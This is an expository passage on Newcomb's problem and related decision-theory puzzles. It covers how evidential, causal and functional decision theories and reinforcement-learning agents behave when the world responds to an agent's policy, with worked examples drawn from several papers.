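The only difference between the two formulas is that the evidential one contains $P(s\mid a)$ where the causal one contains $P(s)$. Causal decision theorists argue that an action under an agent's control should not change the agent's beliefs about things the action cannot affect. Evidential decision theorists reply that if an action is more likely in one hidden state than in another, it is evidence about the hidden state, whether or not it affects that state.

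A third answer, *functional decision theory*, comes from Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. They think of an agent as running a decision procedure, a mathematical function that takes a situation and returns an action. Other things in the world can compute the same function. Agents should therefore consider "which output of their decision function would give rise to the best outcome". If $f$ is the output of the agent's function, the agent chooses the $a$ that maximises

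$$\sum_s P(s\mid do(f=a))\,u(a,s).$$

This looks like the causal formula, but the intervention happens one step earlier. Their slogan is "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." A different output would change the agent's action and also the result wherever else the same function is running, such as in an accurate predictor's model of the agent.

This theory is incomplete. It requires asking what would follow if a function returned something other than what it does return, which is logically impossible, like 7 being even. Soares and Levinstein admit that nobody has a full theory of how to answer such questions, or of how similar two procedures must be before their outputs count as linked. They rely on the answers being clear in the problems they discuss.

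### Boxes, twins and kittens

An evidential agent compares the conditional expectations above and takes one box. A causal agent assigns the same credence $p$ to the opaque box being full whichever option it considers. One box is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,p$ dollars and both boxes are worth $1,000 more, so the agent takes both whatever $p$ is. A functional agent reasons that if its function returned "one box", the predictor's model of that function would very probably have returned it too, and the box would be full, so it takes one box.

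In the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, the agent plays against a psychological twin, who sits in another room with the same options and the same information. As before, each player gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $3 and the other player gets nothing. If the twins choose alike with probability $m$, the agent expects $2m$ dollars conditional on cooperating and $m+3(1-m)$ conditional on defecting. An evidential agent therefore cooperates when $m$ exceeds 0.75. At that threshold, the twin is 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate if the agent cooperates than if it defects, which is the same gap required with readable strangers. The threshold is higher than the 0.5005 in Newcomb's problem because the twin's cooperation is worth only twice the gain from defecting, while Newcomb's million is worth a thousand times the contents of the transparent box.

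A causal agent defects even against an exact copy of itself, because its choice cannot affect the copy's and defecting pays $1 more whatever the copy does. A functional agent cooperates, because two copies of one procedure with the same input must give the same answer. Everitt and colleagues point out that this case can actually occur when a program plays against its own source code. They add that the causal diagrams behind both standard theories do not represent the logical link between the two copies.

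Evidential and functional agents choose differently in the *toxoplasmosis problem*. A parasite makes people ill and also attracts them to cats, and the agent must decide whether to pet a kitten. Petting it adds 1 unit of utility, and having the parasite subtracts 10. Half the population is infected, and 80% of infected people pet the kitten, compared with 20% of uninfected people. Petting the kitten does not cause infection.

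Someone who pets the kitten has an 80% chance of being infected, and someone who leaves it alone has a 20% chance. The evidential values are therefore

$$\text{pet: }0.8(-9)+0.2(1)=-7,\qquad \text{leave: }0.2(-10)+0.8(0)=-2.$$

An evidential agent leaves the kitten alone. A causal agent keeps the chance of infection at 50% in both calculations, gets −4 for petting the kitten and −5 for leaving it alone, and so pets it. The functional formula gives the same numbers, because the parasite does not compute the agent's decision function and a different output would not have made the agent any healthier.

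Evidential decision theorists reply with the *tickle defence*, which the philosopher Ellery Eells championed. If the parasite works by making people want to pet cats, the agent can notice how much it wants to. Once it knows that, petting the kitten is no further evidence of infection, so it can go ahead. Soares and Levinstein therefore prefer a case without a desire that the agent could notice.

A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1 million. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. It sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if there are no termites and she will pay on receiving the letter, or there are termites and she will not pay. She receives the letter. An evidential agent pays, because paying would be evidence that the house has no termites. Causal and functional agents refuse, because paying does not affect whether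 the house has termites.

Suppose that 1% of houses have termites. Homeowners who refuse such letters lose $10,000 on average. Homeowners who pay lose just as much to termites, because their policy only changes when the letters arrive. They also pay $1,000 whenever they don't have termites, so their average loss is $10,990.

### Deciding more than once

Everitt and colleagues extend both standard theories to agents that act, observe and act again. Evidential decision theory splits in two when they do this. At each step, the agent can treat only its next action as evidence, or it can treat its whole policy from then on as evidence. If $h_t$ is the history so far and $\pi_{t:m}$ means that the agent follows policy $\pi$ from step $t$ to the final step $m$, the probability of the next percept is either

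$$P(e_t\mid h_t,a_t)\qquad\text{or}\qquad P(e_t\mid h_t,\pi_{t:m}).$$

Causal decision theory does not split into separate versions for actions and policies. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole policy gives the same probability for the next percept as intervening on the next action alone. The two probabilities match because a later action cannot cause an earlier percept, and an action fixed by an intervention carries no information about the hidden state.

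Their example adds a doctor to the toxoplasmosis problem. The agent may first pay the doctor 4 units to get rid of any parasite. Infected and healthy agents are equally likely to pay. A healthy agent that stays at home always meets a kitten, while an infected one meets a kitten only 20% of the time and falls ill either way.

An agent that treats only its next action as evidence learns nothing about its health from staying at home. It sees a 40% chance of falling ill without meeting a kitten and a 60% chance of meeting one. It knows that it would refuse to pet the kitten, and the chance that it was infected would then be only 1 in 21. Staying at home is worth

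$$0.4(-10)+0.6\left(-\tfrac{10}{21}\right)\approx-4.3,$$

which is worse than the doctor's fee of 4, so it sees the doctor. A causal agent would pet any kitten it met. It values staying at home at −4.4 and sees the doctor too.

An agent that treats its whole policy as evidence takes into account that it *would* refuse a kitten, even before one appears. This lowers the chance of falling ill without meeting one from 40% to about 32% and raises the value of staying at home to −3.5, so the agent skips the doctor. (The exact figure depends on a technicality. Agents who meet no kitten still take a second, pointless action, and the formula includes only those whose pointless action happens to fit the policy. If we instead use the probability that a person who would refuse a kitten is infected, which is 20%, staying at home is worth −2 and the agent still skips the doctor.) This is hard to defend,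 because the agent would refuse the kitten only to avoid bad news, and it then treats its willingness to refuse as evidence that it is healthy.

Everitt and colleagues allow only plans that the agent would still want to carry out when the time came. This rule stops such an agent from also making rain less likely by planning to act out of character whenever it rains, because once it was raining, acting that way would usually be a bad choice.

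The same requirement makes evidential agents turn down free information. Suppose the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. Once it has looked, its choice is no further evidence about the contents, so it will take both boxes whatever it has seen. If the predictor is 99% accurate, an agent that treats only its next action as evidence assigns looking a value of $501,000, and one that treats its whole policy as evidence assigns it $11,000. Both assign $990,000 to not looking and then taking one box. A causal agent is indifferent to looking, because it will take both boxes either way.

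Many people who would take one box do not reason this way. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz found that few of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class were evidential decision theorists. After some discussion, many of the one-boxers agreed that their argument, which was about which choice it is best to commit to, also supported taking one box if both boxes were transparent. An evidential agent would take both boxes in that case.

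### "Why aren't you rich?"

Imagine that 1,000 people who take one box and 1,000 people who take both face a 99% predictor.

| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box full | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $1,001,000 |
| Opaque box empty | 10 people get nothing | 990 people get $1,000 |
| Average | $990,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxers object that two-boxers claim to be rational but end up with less money. Everitt and colleagues side with the one-boxers. They argue that an agent should be judged by how much utility it gets, so it should make crazy-looking decisions if those get the most utility.

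Causal decision theorists reply that the one-boxers got more because the predictor offered them more. Nearly all of them faced a full box, while nearly all the two-boxers faced an empty one, so the two averages compare people with different opportunities. Among people with a full box, those who took both boxes got $1,000 more than those who took one, and the same is true among people with an empty box. Whatever the predictor had put in the box, taking both gave a person $1,000 more than taking one would have.

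In the toxoplasmosis problem, which choice looks better depends on which people are compared. People who leave the kitten alone average −2 and people who pet it average −7, so a kitten-avoider could cite the better average as a reason to avoid it. Yet Everitt and colleagues count petting as the winning move because they compare people with the same infection status, just as a causal decision theorist compares people with the same box contents. Anyone who wants to take one box and also pet the kitten needs a reason to hold the parasite fixed but not the contents of the box. Functional decision theory's reason is that the contents depend on the agent's decision function, while the parasite does not. Everitt and colleagues do not settle on a theory, and conclude that neither standard theory is the final answer, since each loses in one of the two problems.

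Causal agents do agree that it pays to be someone who takes one box, provided they can arrange it in time. Everitt and colleagues offer the agent a contract that costs $300,000 and fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. If the offer comes before the prediction, a causal agent signs, because signing causes the predictor to expect one box. It ends up with $700,000. An evidential agent would take one box anyway, so it declines the contract and expects $990,000. If the offer comes after the prediction, the causal agent declines too. Its position is consistent, but it is willing to pay $300,000 for a disposition that the evidential agent has for nothing. (Whether a problem that rewards people for their dispositions is a fair test of their choices is a further dispute.)

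Professional philosophers disagree about the answer. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, from the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39% of the 1,071 philosophers who answered the question favoured two boxes, 31% favoured one and 31% gave some other answer. Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Support for two boxes was much higher among decision theorists. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a forum post that breaks the answers down by field, 73% of 48 decision theorists favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. Studying the arguments may turn people into two-boxers, or the field may attract people who already think causally.

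### Could the agent be inside the prediction?

A causal agent may have its own reason to take one box. One way to predict an agent's choice is to simulate the agent. If the simulated agent's experience is just like the real one's, the agent cannot tell which of the two it is. If it is the simulated one, its choice *causes* the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.

Let $c$ be the agent's credence that it is the simulation, and suppose that it cares about the real agent's winnings in either case. Taking one box gains $1,000,000 if it is the simulation and loses $1,000 if it is not, so the advantage of one box is

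$$1{,}000{,}000\,c-1{,}000\,(1-c).$$

With $c$ at one half, this comes to $499,500. A causal agent takes one box if its credence is above about 1 in 1,000.

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out how far this idea extends. They first consider a predictor that is right only 75% of the time, which we can model as tossing a coin. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. There is disagreement about how confident the agent should be that it is the simulation. On one view, heads and tails each get a credence of one half, and the half for tails is divided equally between the real agent and the simulation, so $c$ is one quarter. On another, each of the three situations the agent could be in (real after heads, real after tails, simulated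 after tails) gets equal credence, so $c$ is one third. Taking one box is better on both views, by about $249,000 on the first and $333,000 on the second.

To deal with other problems, Cooper and colleagues need a standard for what the agent *should* do. They use the *ex ante* optimal policy, which is the one the agent would have chosen to commit to beforehand, given how the world responds to policies. They then ask whether a causal agent could accept this policy from the inside. For that, the policy must be a *ratifiable policy*, one that takes only actions that are best given that the agent is following that very policy. (Not every action can pass this test. In the problem called Death in Damascus, Death waits in whichever city he predicts the agent will choose, so an agent that has settled on either city would rather be in the other.)

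The *ex ante* optimal policy is ratifiable in a wide range of problems. This holds whenever running some finite number of simulations and combining their choices would reproduce the world's response to the policy. Cooper and colleagues also develop a version of this result that needs no literal simulations and covers every response that varies smoothly with the policy (technically, every differentiable one).

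Other policies may also be ratifiable, and some of them are bad. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. Theodora has taken a drug that stops her forming memories, and she chooses on two separate awakenings. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. On each awakening, she acts as if she had run three simulations of Dorothea, copying the majority's choice with probability 5/6 and doing the opposite otherwise. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea gives herself a 1 in 7 chance of being real.

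Three policies are ratifiable. Dorothea can cooperate with probability 0.88, which is the best possible policy and gives her 2.19 on average. She can always defect, which gives her 2.08. Or she can cooperate with probability 0.36, which is the worst possible policy and gives her 1.68. The worst policy is ratifiable because ratifiability tests only whether a tiny shift towards some action would help, and the graph of average payoff against the probability of cooperating is flat at its lowest point as well as at its highest. The theory therefore allows a causal agent who thinks she may be a simulation to choose well in this problem, but doesn't require her to.

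If the world's response can jump, causal reasoning may not even permit the best policy. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one decision problem there is a single best policy, and no causal agent can accept it, whatever reasonable beliefs the agent has about where it might be. They call beliefs reasonable if the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, thinks its choice makes a difference there, and gives no credence to being in a situation that could not occur. An ordinary predictor could cause such a jump if it had access to the agent's program. It might calculate the exact probability that the agent takes one box, and fill the box only if that probability is above one half.

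Many predictions also involve no simulation. The raters who beat chance using only a gender label did not simulate anyone. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might still identify with a prediction that is sure to match what the agent does, on the grounds that only behaviour matters. This is easier to accept for a perfect model of the agent than for a statistical guess.

Functional decision theory has a similar problem. Soares and Levinstein assume that a good predictor uses much the same decision procedure as the agent. But suppose the predictor bases its prediction on a gene that also influences how people choose. The agent would have had the same gene even if its function had given a different output, so the functional formula treats this box as it treats the parasite, and the agent takes both boxes. A functional agent might therefore take one box from one predictor and both from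 another, even if both predictors have been right 99% of the time. The usual statement of Newcomb's problem doesn't specify how the predictor makes its prediction.

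## Can an agent learn to act well when the world responds to its policy?

An agent that meets the same predictor many times may not need to know how the predictor works. It can try different choices and repeat whichever brings the most reward. Learning this way from numerical rewards is called *reinforcement learning*. It works well when the world responds only to the agent's actions. When the world also responds to the agent's policy, the outcome depends on whether the agent tracks the rewards from each action or from each policy.

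### Newcomb's problem with repeated play

Bell and colleagues call a problem of this kind a *Newcomblike decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions and a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes a reward one step later worth only $\gamma$ times as much. It also has a transition function $T(s,a,\pi)$ and a reward function $R(s,a,s',\pi)$, which both depend on the agent's policy $\pi$ as well as on the state and the action. If neither function depends on $\pi$, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. Both functions are defined even for actions the policy never takes, so we can ask what reward an agent that always takes one box would get if it took both.

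In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains 5 and the opaque box contains 10 or nothing. The agent takes one box with probability $p$. The predictor knows $p$ but not how the agent's randomising will turn out, and it fills the opaque box with probability $p$. The expected rewards are

$$q(\text{one box})=10p,\qquad q(\text{both})=10p+5.$$

Under any fixed policy, taking both boxes is worth 5 more. But the average reward of the policy as a whole is

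$$p\cdot 10p+(1-p)(10p+5)=5+5p,$$

which is highest at $p=1$. An agent that always takes one box gets 10 per round, and an agent that always takes both gets 5.

In most versions of the problem, the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise in a way the predictor fails to foresee. Bell and colleagues point out that this is an ordinary decision process. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking one box gives an average reward of 9 and taking both gives 6, so an agent that compares the two averages will learn to take one box. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016), unmodified learning algorithms likewise ended up with the choice that maximises expected utility. Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for AI, because a program can choose pseudo-randomly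 while anyone with its source code can estimate the probabilities.

Standard learning methods rely on the *Bellman optimality equation*. Under this equation, the value of the best policy equals the value of taking the best single action now and following the best policy afterwards. Working backwards from the last step relies on the same idea. The equation fails in this version of Newcomb's problem, because the best policy is worth 10 but taking both boxes would be worth 15 to an agent that follows that policy. An agent that starts with the best policy and tries to improve it one action at a time will therefore abandon it.

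### Best policies and ratifiable policies

An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that doesn't randomise, but a Newcomblike one may not. One example is *Death in Damascus*, in which Death waits wherever he expects the agent to go. The agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and gets a reward of 10 for escaping and 0 for dying. If the agent and Death each independently pick Damascus with probability $d$, the agent's average reward is $20d(1-d)$. This is 0 if the agent always picks the same city, and reaches its maximum of 5 when the agent gives each city an equal chance.

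The equal mixture is also ratifiable, since both cities are worth 5 to an agent that follows it. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes, because taking both is worth more than taking one under every policy.

A Newcomblike process is *continuous* if its transitions and rewards change without jumps as the policy changes. Bell and colleagues show that every continuous process has both a best policy and a ratifiable one. A best policy exists because the average reward is a continuous function of the policy, and a continuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches its maximum.

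Kakutani's theorem implies that a ratifiable policy exists. The theorem applies to the rule that maps each policy to the set of all policies that use only the best actions given the first policy. The set is never empty, because some action is always best. It is convex, because a mixture of best actions contains only best actions. Continuity ensures that the rule meets the theorem's condition on limits. Some policy therefore belongs to its own set, which makes it ratifiable.

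There may be no best policy, or no ratifiable one, if the world's response can jump as the policy changes. Suppose the predictor fills the box only if $p$ is above one half. A policy with $p=0.51$ earns 12.45 and one with $p=0.501$ earns 12.495, but $p=0.5$ earns only 2.5, so there is no best policy. Or suppose Death goes to Damascus whenever $d$ is at least one half, and otherwise to Aleppo. Then every policy gives some probability to the city where the agent is certain to die, even though the other city is safe, so no policy is ratifiable.

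Bell and colleagues expect many real cases to be continuous. Even a predictor with the agent's source code may be unable to calculate the exact probabilities, but it can run the code many times and count the results. Its response then varies smoothly with the policy.

### Why learners abandon the best policy

A *value-based* learner keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. In the widely used method called Q-learning, after the agent receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it updates the estimate by

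$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right),$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$ controls how far each new experience moves the estimate. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but it sometimes tries others in case they have become better.

Suppose such an agent starts Newcomb's problem by choosing at random, so $p$ is one half. Its estimates approach 5 for one box and 10 for both, so it begins to take both boxes more often. When $p$ has fallen to 0.1, the two choices are worth 1 and 6. Eventually they are worth 0 and 5, and the agent takes both boxes nearly every time. Its estimates can be accurate throughout, but it still ends up earning half of what it could have, because it credits the reward to the action when most of the reward depends on the policy.

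Bell and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Suppose an agent comes to take only the actions with the highest estimates, and its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. Then it can settle only on a ratifiable policy, at least in the states it keeps visiting. If it settled on any other policy, some action would be better than one it was taking, and it would change its behaviour once its estimates reflected this. Q-learning and two similar methods meet the accuracy condition in every continuous process, provided the agent keeps trying every action and uses suitable learning rates.

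A ratifiable policy may be the best one, as it is in Death in Damascus. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the agent's policy, some value-based learners find the best policy, which is to play each move a third of the time. But a problem can also have several ratifiable policies, some much worse than others. In one example, an agent plays a game with an opponent that always follows the same policy as the agent. Each player gets 2 if both choose $a$, 1 if both choose $b$, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing $a$ and always choosing $b$ are both ratifiable. So is choosing $a$ with probability one third, which earns an average of only 0.67, the lowest of any policy.

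If the agent eventually stops exploring, the result is weaker. The actions it keeps taking must be equally good, but an action it no longer tries could be better. An agent that stopped trying both boxes early enough could therefore keep taking one box forever, but only because it never found out how much two boxes would pay. Stopping exploration doesn't always let the agent keep the best policy, however. In another example, the first action's reward is always 1 higher than the second's, but both rewards are much lower if the agent's policy is far from an even mixture. The best policy takes the first action 50.5% of the time. A learner that keeps taking both actions will notice the difference in reward and drift away from this policy.

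### Learners that never settle

A ratifiable policy always exists in a continuous process, but a learner may not reach one. Whether it does depends largely on how it turns its estimates of the actions' values into choices. An *ε-greedy* agent takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it tries something else. A *softmax* agent takes each action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q(a)/\beta}$, where $Q(a)$ is the action's estimated value. The temperature $\beta$ usually starts high, which makes the choices nearly random, and then falls towards zero.

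An ε-greedy agent whose exploration fades can't converge on a policy in Death in Damascus, because it always strongly favours one city, while the only ratifiable policy favours neither. It goes to Damascus until its estimate for Damascus falls below its estimate for Aleppo, and then it switches. Over time it may visit each city half the time, but Death responds to each day's policy. An agent that goes to its favoured city with 99% probability therefore earns about 0.2, while one that flips a coin every day earns 5.

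Softmax agents can do better. Bell and colleagues tested them on *Asymmetric Death in Damascus*, where meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability $x$, the expected reward is $10x$ in Damascus and $10-5x$ in Aleppo. These are equal at $x = 2/3$, which is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one, with an average reward of 6.67.

They set the temperature at step $n$ to $n^{-k}$, so that a larger $k$ means faster cooling, and ran the agent 20,000 times for each value of $k$ they tested. They counted a run as successful if the agent valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 steps, since an agent that always went there would value it at only 5. The agents reliably succeeded when the cooling was slow enough. The success rate had a kink at $k=0.5$, which remained when they ran the agent 510,000 times for each of several values between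 0.5 and 0.55.

Slow cooling is not always enough. In the *Repellor Problem*, there are three actions in a cycle, and the expected reward of action $a_i$ is

$$\pi(a_{i+1})+4\cdot 13^3\,\pi(a_i)\prod_{j}\left(\pi(a_j)-\tfrac14\right),$$

where $a_4$ means $a_1$, and the second term applies only while every action has a probability of at least one quarter. Because of the first term, each action does well when the next one in the cycle is common, so the agent chases its own policy around the cycle. The second term makes an action more rewarding the more often the agent takes it. Near the even mixture this effect is the stronger one, so any small imbalance grows.

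The even mixture is the only ratifiable policy. It earns about 2.0, while a policy that gives any action a probability below one quarter earns at most 0.33. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax agent will, with probability 1, never settle on any policy if it keeps exploring, lowers its temperature towards zero and uses the same learning rate for every action.

A more familiar game seems to cause the same problem. In *loss-averse rock-paper-scissors*, a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent chooses each move with the same probabilities as the agent. Always playing rock is one of the best policies, because every game is a draw. But paper would beat an opponent who always plays rock, so the policy is not ratifiable. The only ratifiable policy is to play each move a third of the time, which averages −3 per game.

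Bell and colleagues ran five softmax agents and five ε-greedy agents on this game. The ε-greedy agents, which explored 1% of the time, kept changing their favourite move but stayed with each one for longer and longer, so even the overall share of games in which they played rock kept rising and falling. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither kind of agent can settle, but did not prove it.

| Problem | Best policy | Average reward | Ratifiable policies | Average reward |
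|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Always one box | 10 | Always both boxes | 5 |
| Death in Damascus | Each city half the time | 5 | Each city half the time | 5 |
| Asymmetric Death in Damascus | Aleppo two thirds of the time | 6.67 | Aleppo two thirds of the time | 6.67 |
| Matching an opponent on $a$ or $b$ | Always $a$ | 2 | Always $a$; always $b$; $a$ one third of the time | 2; 1; 0.67 |
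| Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors | Always the same move | 0 | Each move a third of the time | −3 |

### Keeping score of whole policies

An agent could instead record how much reward it gets from each policy. In Newcomb's problem, it could follow one value of $p$ for a few hundred rounds, note its average reward, and then try another value. It would find that the average rises with $p$ and would end up taking one box.

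Trying every policy takes a long time when there are many. With 20 states and two actions in each, there are over a million policies that don't randomise, and infinitely many that do. Each trial must also last long enough for the world to respond, which is why alternating a self-driving car's style from day to day gave the wrong answer. Bell and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn to predict a policy's value from a description of the policy, so that it would not have to try every one, but they note that it is uncertain whether this is practical.

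An agent that already knows how the world responds can calculate the best policy. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compares whole policies. A Bayesian agent gives every hypothesis a probability and averages over the hypotheses. An *infra-Bayesian* agent can leave some of these probabilities unspecified, and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst case its hypotheses allow.

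In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains $1 and the opaque box contains $10 or nothing. The agent takes one box with probability $p$, and a predictor of accuracy $\alpha$ fills the opaque box with probability $p(2\alpha-1)+(1-\alpha)$. The agent also gets the extra dollar with probability $1-p$. Its average winnings are therefore

$$10\left[p(2\alpha-1)+1-\alpha\right]+(1-p)=11-10\alpha+p\,(20\alpha-11).$$

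The winnings rise with $p$ if $20\alpha$ is greater than 11, that is, if the accuracy is above 0.55. Below 0.55 they fall with $p$, and at exactly 0.55 every policy earns the same. The agent chose the best policy on both sides of the threshold.

The agent did not learn to do this. Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and they state that it had nothing left to learn. With everything known, only one case was possible, so it was also the worst case. The infra-Bayesian rule therefore gave the same answer as an ordinary expected-value calculation over policies.

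The worst-case rule did matter in another of their experiments, where the rewards did not depend on the policy. The agent chose between two arms of a slot machine, and in risky worlds the better-paying arm could also cost it 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky but a Bayesian agent started out 99% sure its world was safe, the Bayesian agent typically lost about 610 compared with the best possible play, and the infra-Bayesian agent lost about 10. When 99% of worlds were safe and the Bayesian agent knew it, the Bayesian agent typically lost 0.4 and the infra-Bayesian agent about 40.

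An infra-Bayesian agent could in principle learn to take one box. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* describes a suitable hypothesis. It covers every policy that a perfect predictor might have predicted, without assigning them probabilities. Cases where the agent's action contradicts the prediction are logically impossible and add nothing to the agent's expected loss. The worst case for an agent that takes one box is then that the predictor expected this and filled the box. An agent that considers this hypothesis must learn to take one box to do nearly as well as possible over many rounds.

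The method requires a condition called *pseudocausality*. This condition fails if a suboptimal policy differs from the best one only in situations that the suboptimal policy never brings about. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second box only if the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. An agent that would take both never sees the second box full, so it never reaches the situation where its policy differs from the best one. The infra-Bayesian agent learns to expect the second box to be empty whatever its policy, and gets only the $1,000.

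A little noise in the predictor solves the problem. Suppose it fills the box by mistake 1% of the time. An agent that always takes only the full box when it sees one will eventually do so after a mistake, which contradicts the hypothesis that the predictor expected it to take both. After 500 rounds, the hypothesis that the predictor expected every time that the agent would take both has less than 1% of its original weight. With enough rounds, the agent's best policy is to take only the full box when it sees one.

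### Environments that simulate the agent

A Newcomblike process responds to the probabilities with which an agent acts. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) goes further by giving the environment a copy of the agent. These *extended environments* can run the copy through any history, including one that could never happen, and base the next reward on what the copy does. The paper treats Newcomblike processes as the special case in which the copy's history differs from the real one only in its latest observation.

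In one of these environments, called Tempting Button, the agent sees a button on 25% of turns. It gets a reward of +1 for pushing the button and −1 for ignoring it. On the other 75% of turns, the agent's action makes no difference. The environment runs the copy to determine whether the agent would have pushed a button if there had been one, and gives a reward of −1 if so and +1 if not. An agent that always pushes the button averages −0.5 per turn, and one that never pushes it averages +0.5.

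Pushing is always better once the button is there, so the only ratifiable policy is to always push. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps each. Three of them averaged a reward between −0.45 and −0.50 per turn, which corresponds to pushing at least 95% of the buttons. The fourth, PPO, averaged −0.24, which corresponds to pushing about 74%.

Two agents that behave identically in every situation they can reach may still earn different rewards in an extended environment. Alexander and colleagues prove this with an environment whose rewards depend on what the agent would do after an action it never takes. Their "reality check" uses this fact to improve existing agents. The modified agent checks whether it would have taken every action in its history. If not, it repeats one fixed action from then on. The agent never fails this check in a real history,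 so the modification changes only what a simulation of the agent would do, which makes some environments easier to predict.

Across 25 environments and their opposites (the same environments with the rewards reversed), the check raised PPO's average score from 0.07 to 0.33 and that of another algorithm, DQN, from 0.52 to 0.61. Two other learning algorithms gained less. But a crude agent that repeats any action until it is punished scored 0.76 without the check, higher than all of them. Alexander and colleagues say this happened because their test environments were simple, so the scores are weak evidence about how well an agent can reason about itself.

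An agent can also receive its own hypothetical behaviour as an observation. *Pseudo-visibility* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2021) describes a video game whose designers want the guards to pretend that they can't see a certain player. In training, a guard is penalized if it acts differently from how it would have acted with the player erased from view. Alexander and Pedersen modify the guard so that it sees both the scene and the action it would have taken without the player. It can then learn an ordinary rule, to copy that action unless something else matters more. They argue informally that this should help, but report no experiment.

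This would not be enough for Tempting Button. An agent that could see its own hypothetical choice could predict its rewards on turns without a button. But when a button appeared, pushing it would still give 2 more reward than ignoring it, so an agent that scores single actions would push it.

### Retraining as the world changes

Companies often deploy a policy, collect data on how it performs, train a better policy on the data and deploy that one. If users or other drivers adapt to each new policy, data collected under the old policy will no longer describe their behavior once the new one is deployed. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) studies this process, extending earlier work on predictions that change what they predict.

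They write $M(\pi)$ for the world that results from deploying policy $\pi$. A policy is *performatively optimal* if it earns the most in the world that it produces, and *performatively stable* if no other policy would earn more in that same world. A stable policy is therefore much the same thing as a ratifiable one. In their example, an agent takes action $a$ with probability $\theta$, and the two actions pay

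$$r(a)=\tfrac12-\epsilon\theta,\qquad r(b)=\tfrac12+\epsilon\theta.$$

Action $b$ gives more reward than $a$ whenever $\theta$ is above zero, so the only stable policy is always to take $b$, which gives an average reward of ½ per step. The average reward of a policy is $\tfrac12+\epsilon\theta-2\epsilon\theta^2$, which reaches its maximum of $\tfrac12+\epsilon/8$ when $\theta$ is one quarter. The optimal policy takes $a$ some of the time because doing so increases the reward for $b$.

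Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable policy if the objective includes a penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions, and the penalty is large enough compared with the world's response to the policy. With ten states and a discount factor of 0.9, the theorem requires the penalty's weight to exceed about 3.8 million times $(2\epsilon_r+50\epsilon_p)$, where $\epsilon_r$ and $\epsilon_p$ measure how strongly rewards and transitions respond. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so retraining may work in many cases that the theorem does not cover.

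When the world can respond abruptly, there may be no single stable policy. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) studies a learner that draws a policy at random at the start of each episode, with the world responding to the policy drawn. However abruptly the world responds, a simple learning rule always leads to a locally stable mixture of policies, which means that no small adjustment to the policies would help on average, given the worlds they produce. A larger change may still look better, and in some problems this is true of every possible mixture.

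Mandal's example is a chain of stages that the agent must survive to earn any reward. At each stage it picks between a safe action and one that is fatal with some probability, for example 20%. The world responds to the agent's policy by making the same action safe at every stage, whichever gives the agent the lower chance of survival. Suppose there are ten stages and the agent chooses almost evenly at each. In each episode, it randomly picks one action to favor slightly throughout. Each action is then safe in half the episodes, and the agent survives about 35% of the time. Changing its choice at one stage would raise its chance of survival when one action is safe and lower it by the same amount when the other is.

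In these worlds, always taking the first action would do much better than the current mixture. The agent would survive for certain in half of them and 11% of the time in the other half, an average of 55%. But if the agent adopted this policy, the world would make the first action the dangerous one, and the agent would survive only 11% of the time. Stability depends on how policies compare in the worlds that the current mixture produces, so an unstable mixture can still be better than the policy that seems to beat it.

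Mandal proves that a similar learning rule comes within a certain distance of global stability if the world's transitions always stay close to some fixed pattern. The distance can be large when the agent gives future rewards a lot of weight. With a discount factor of 0.9 and transition probabilities that never differ from the pattern by more than 0.001 in total, the guaranteed distance is 0.9, out of a maximum possible reward of 10.

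Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that seeks the optimal policy instead of a stable one. It tries slightly different policies, lets the world respond to each, and uses the differences in total reward to estimate which way to adjust the policy. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, taking one box 50% of the time earns 7.50 and taking one box 51% of the time earns 7.55. This method would therefore move towards taking one box, whereas a value-based learner moves away from it.

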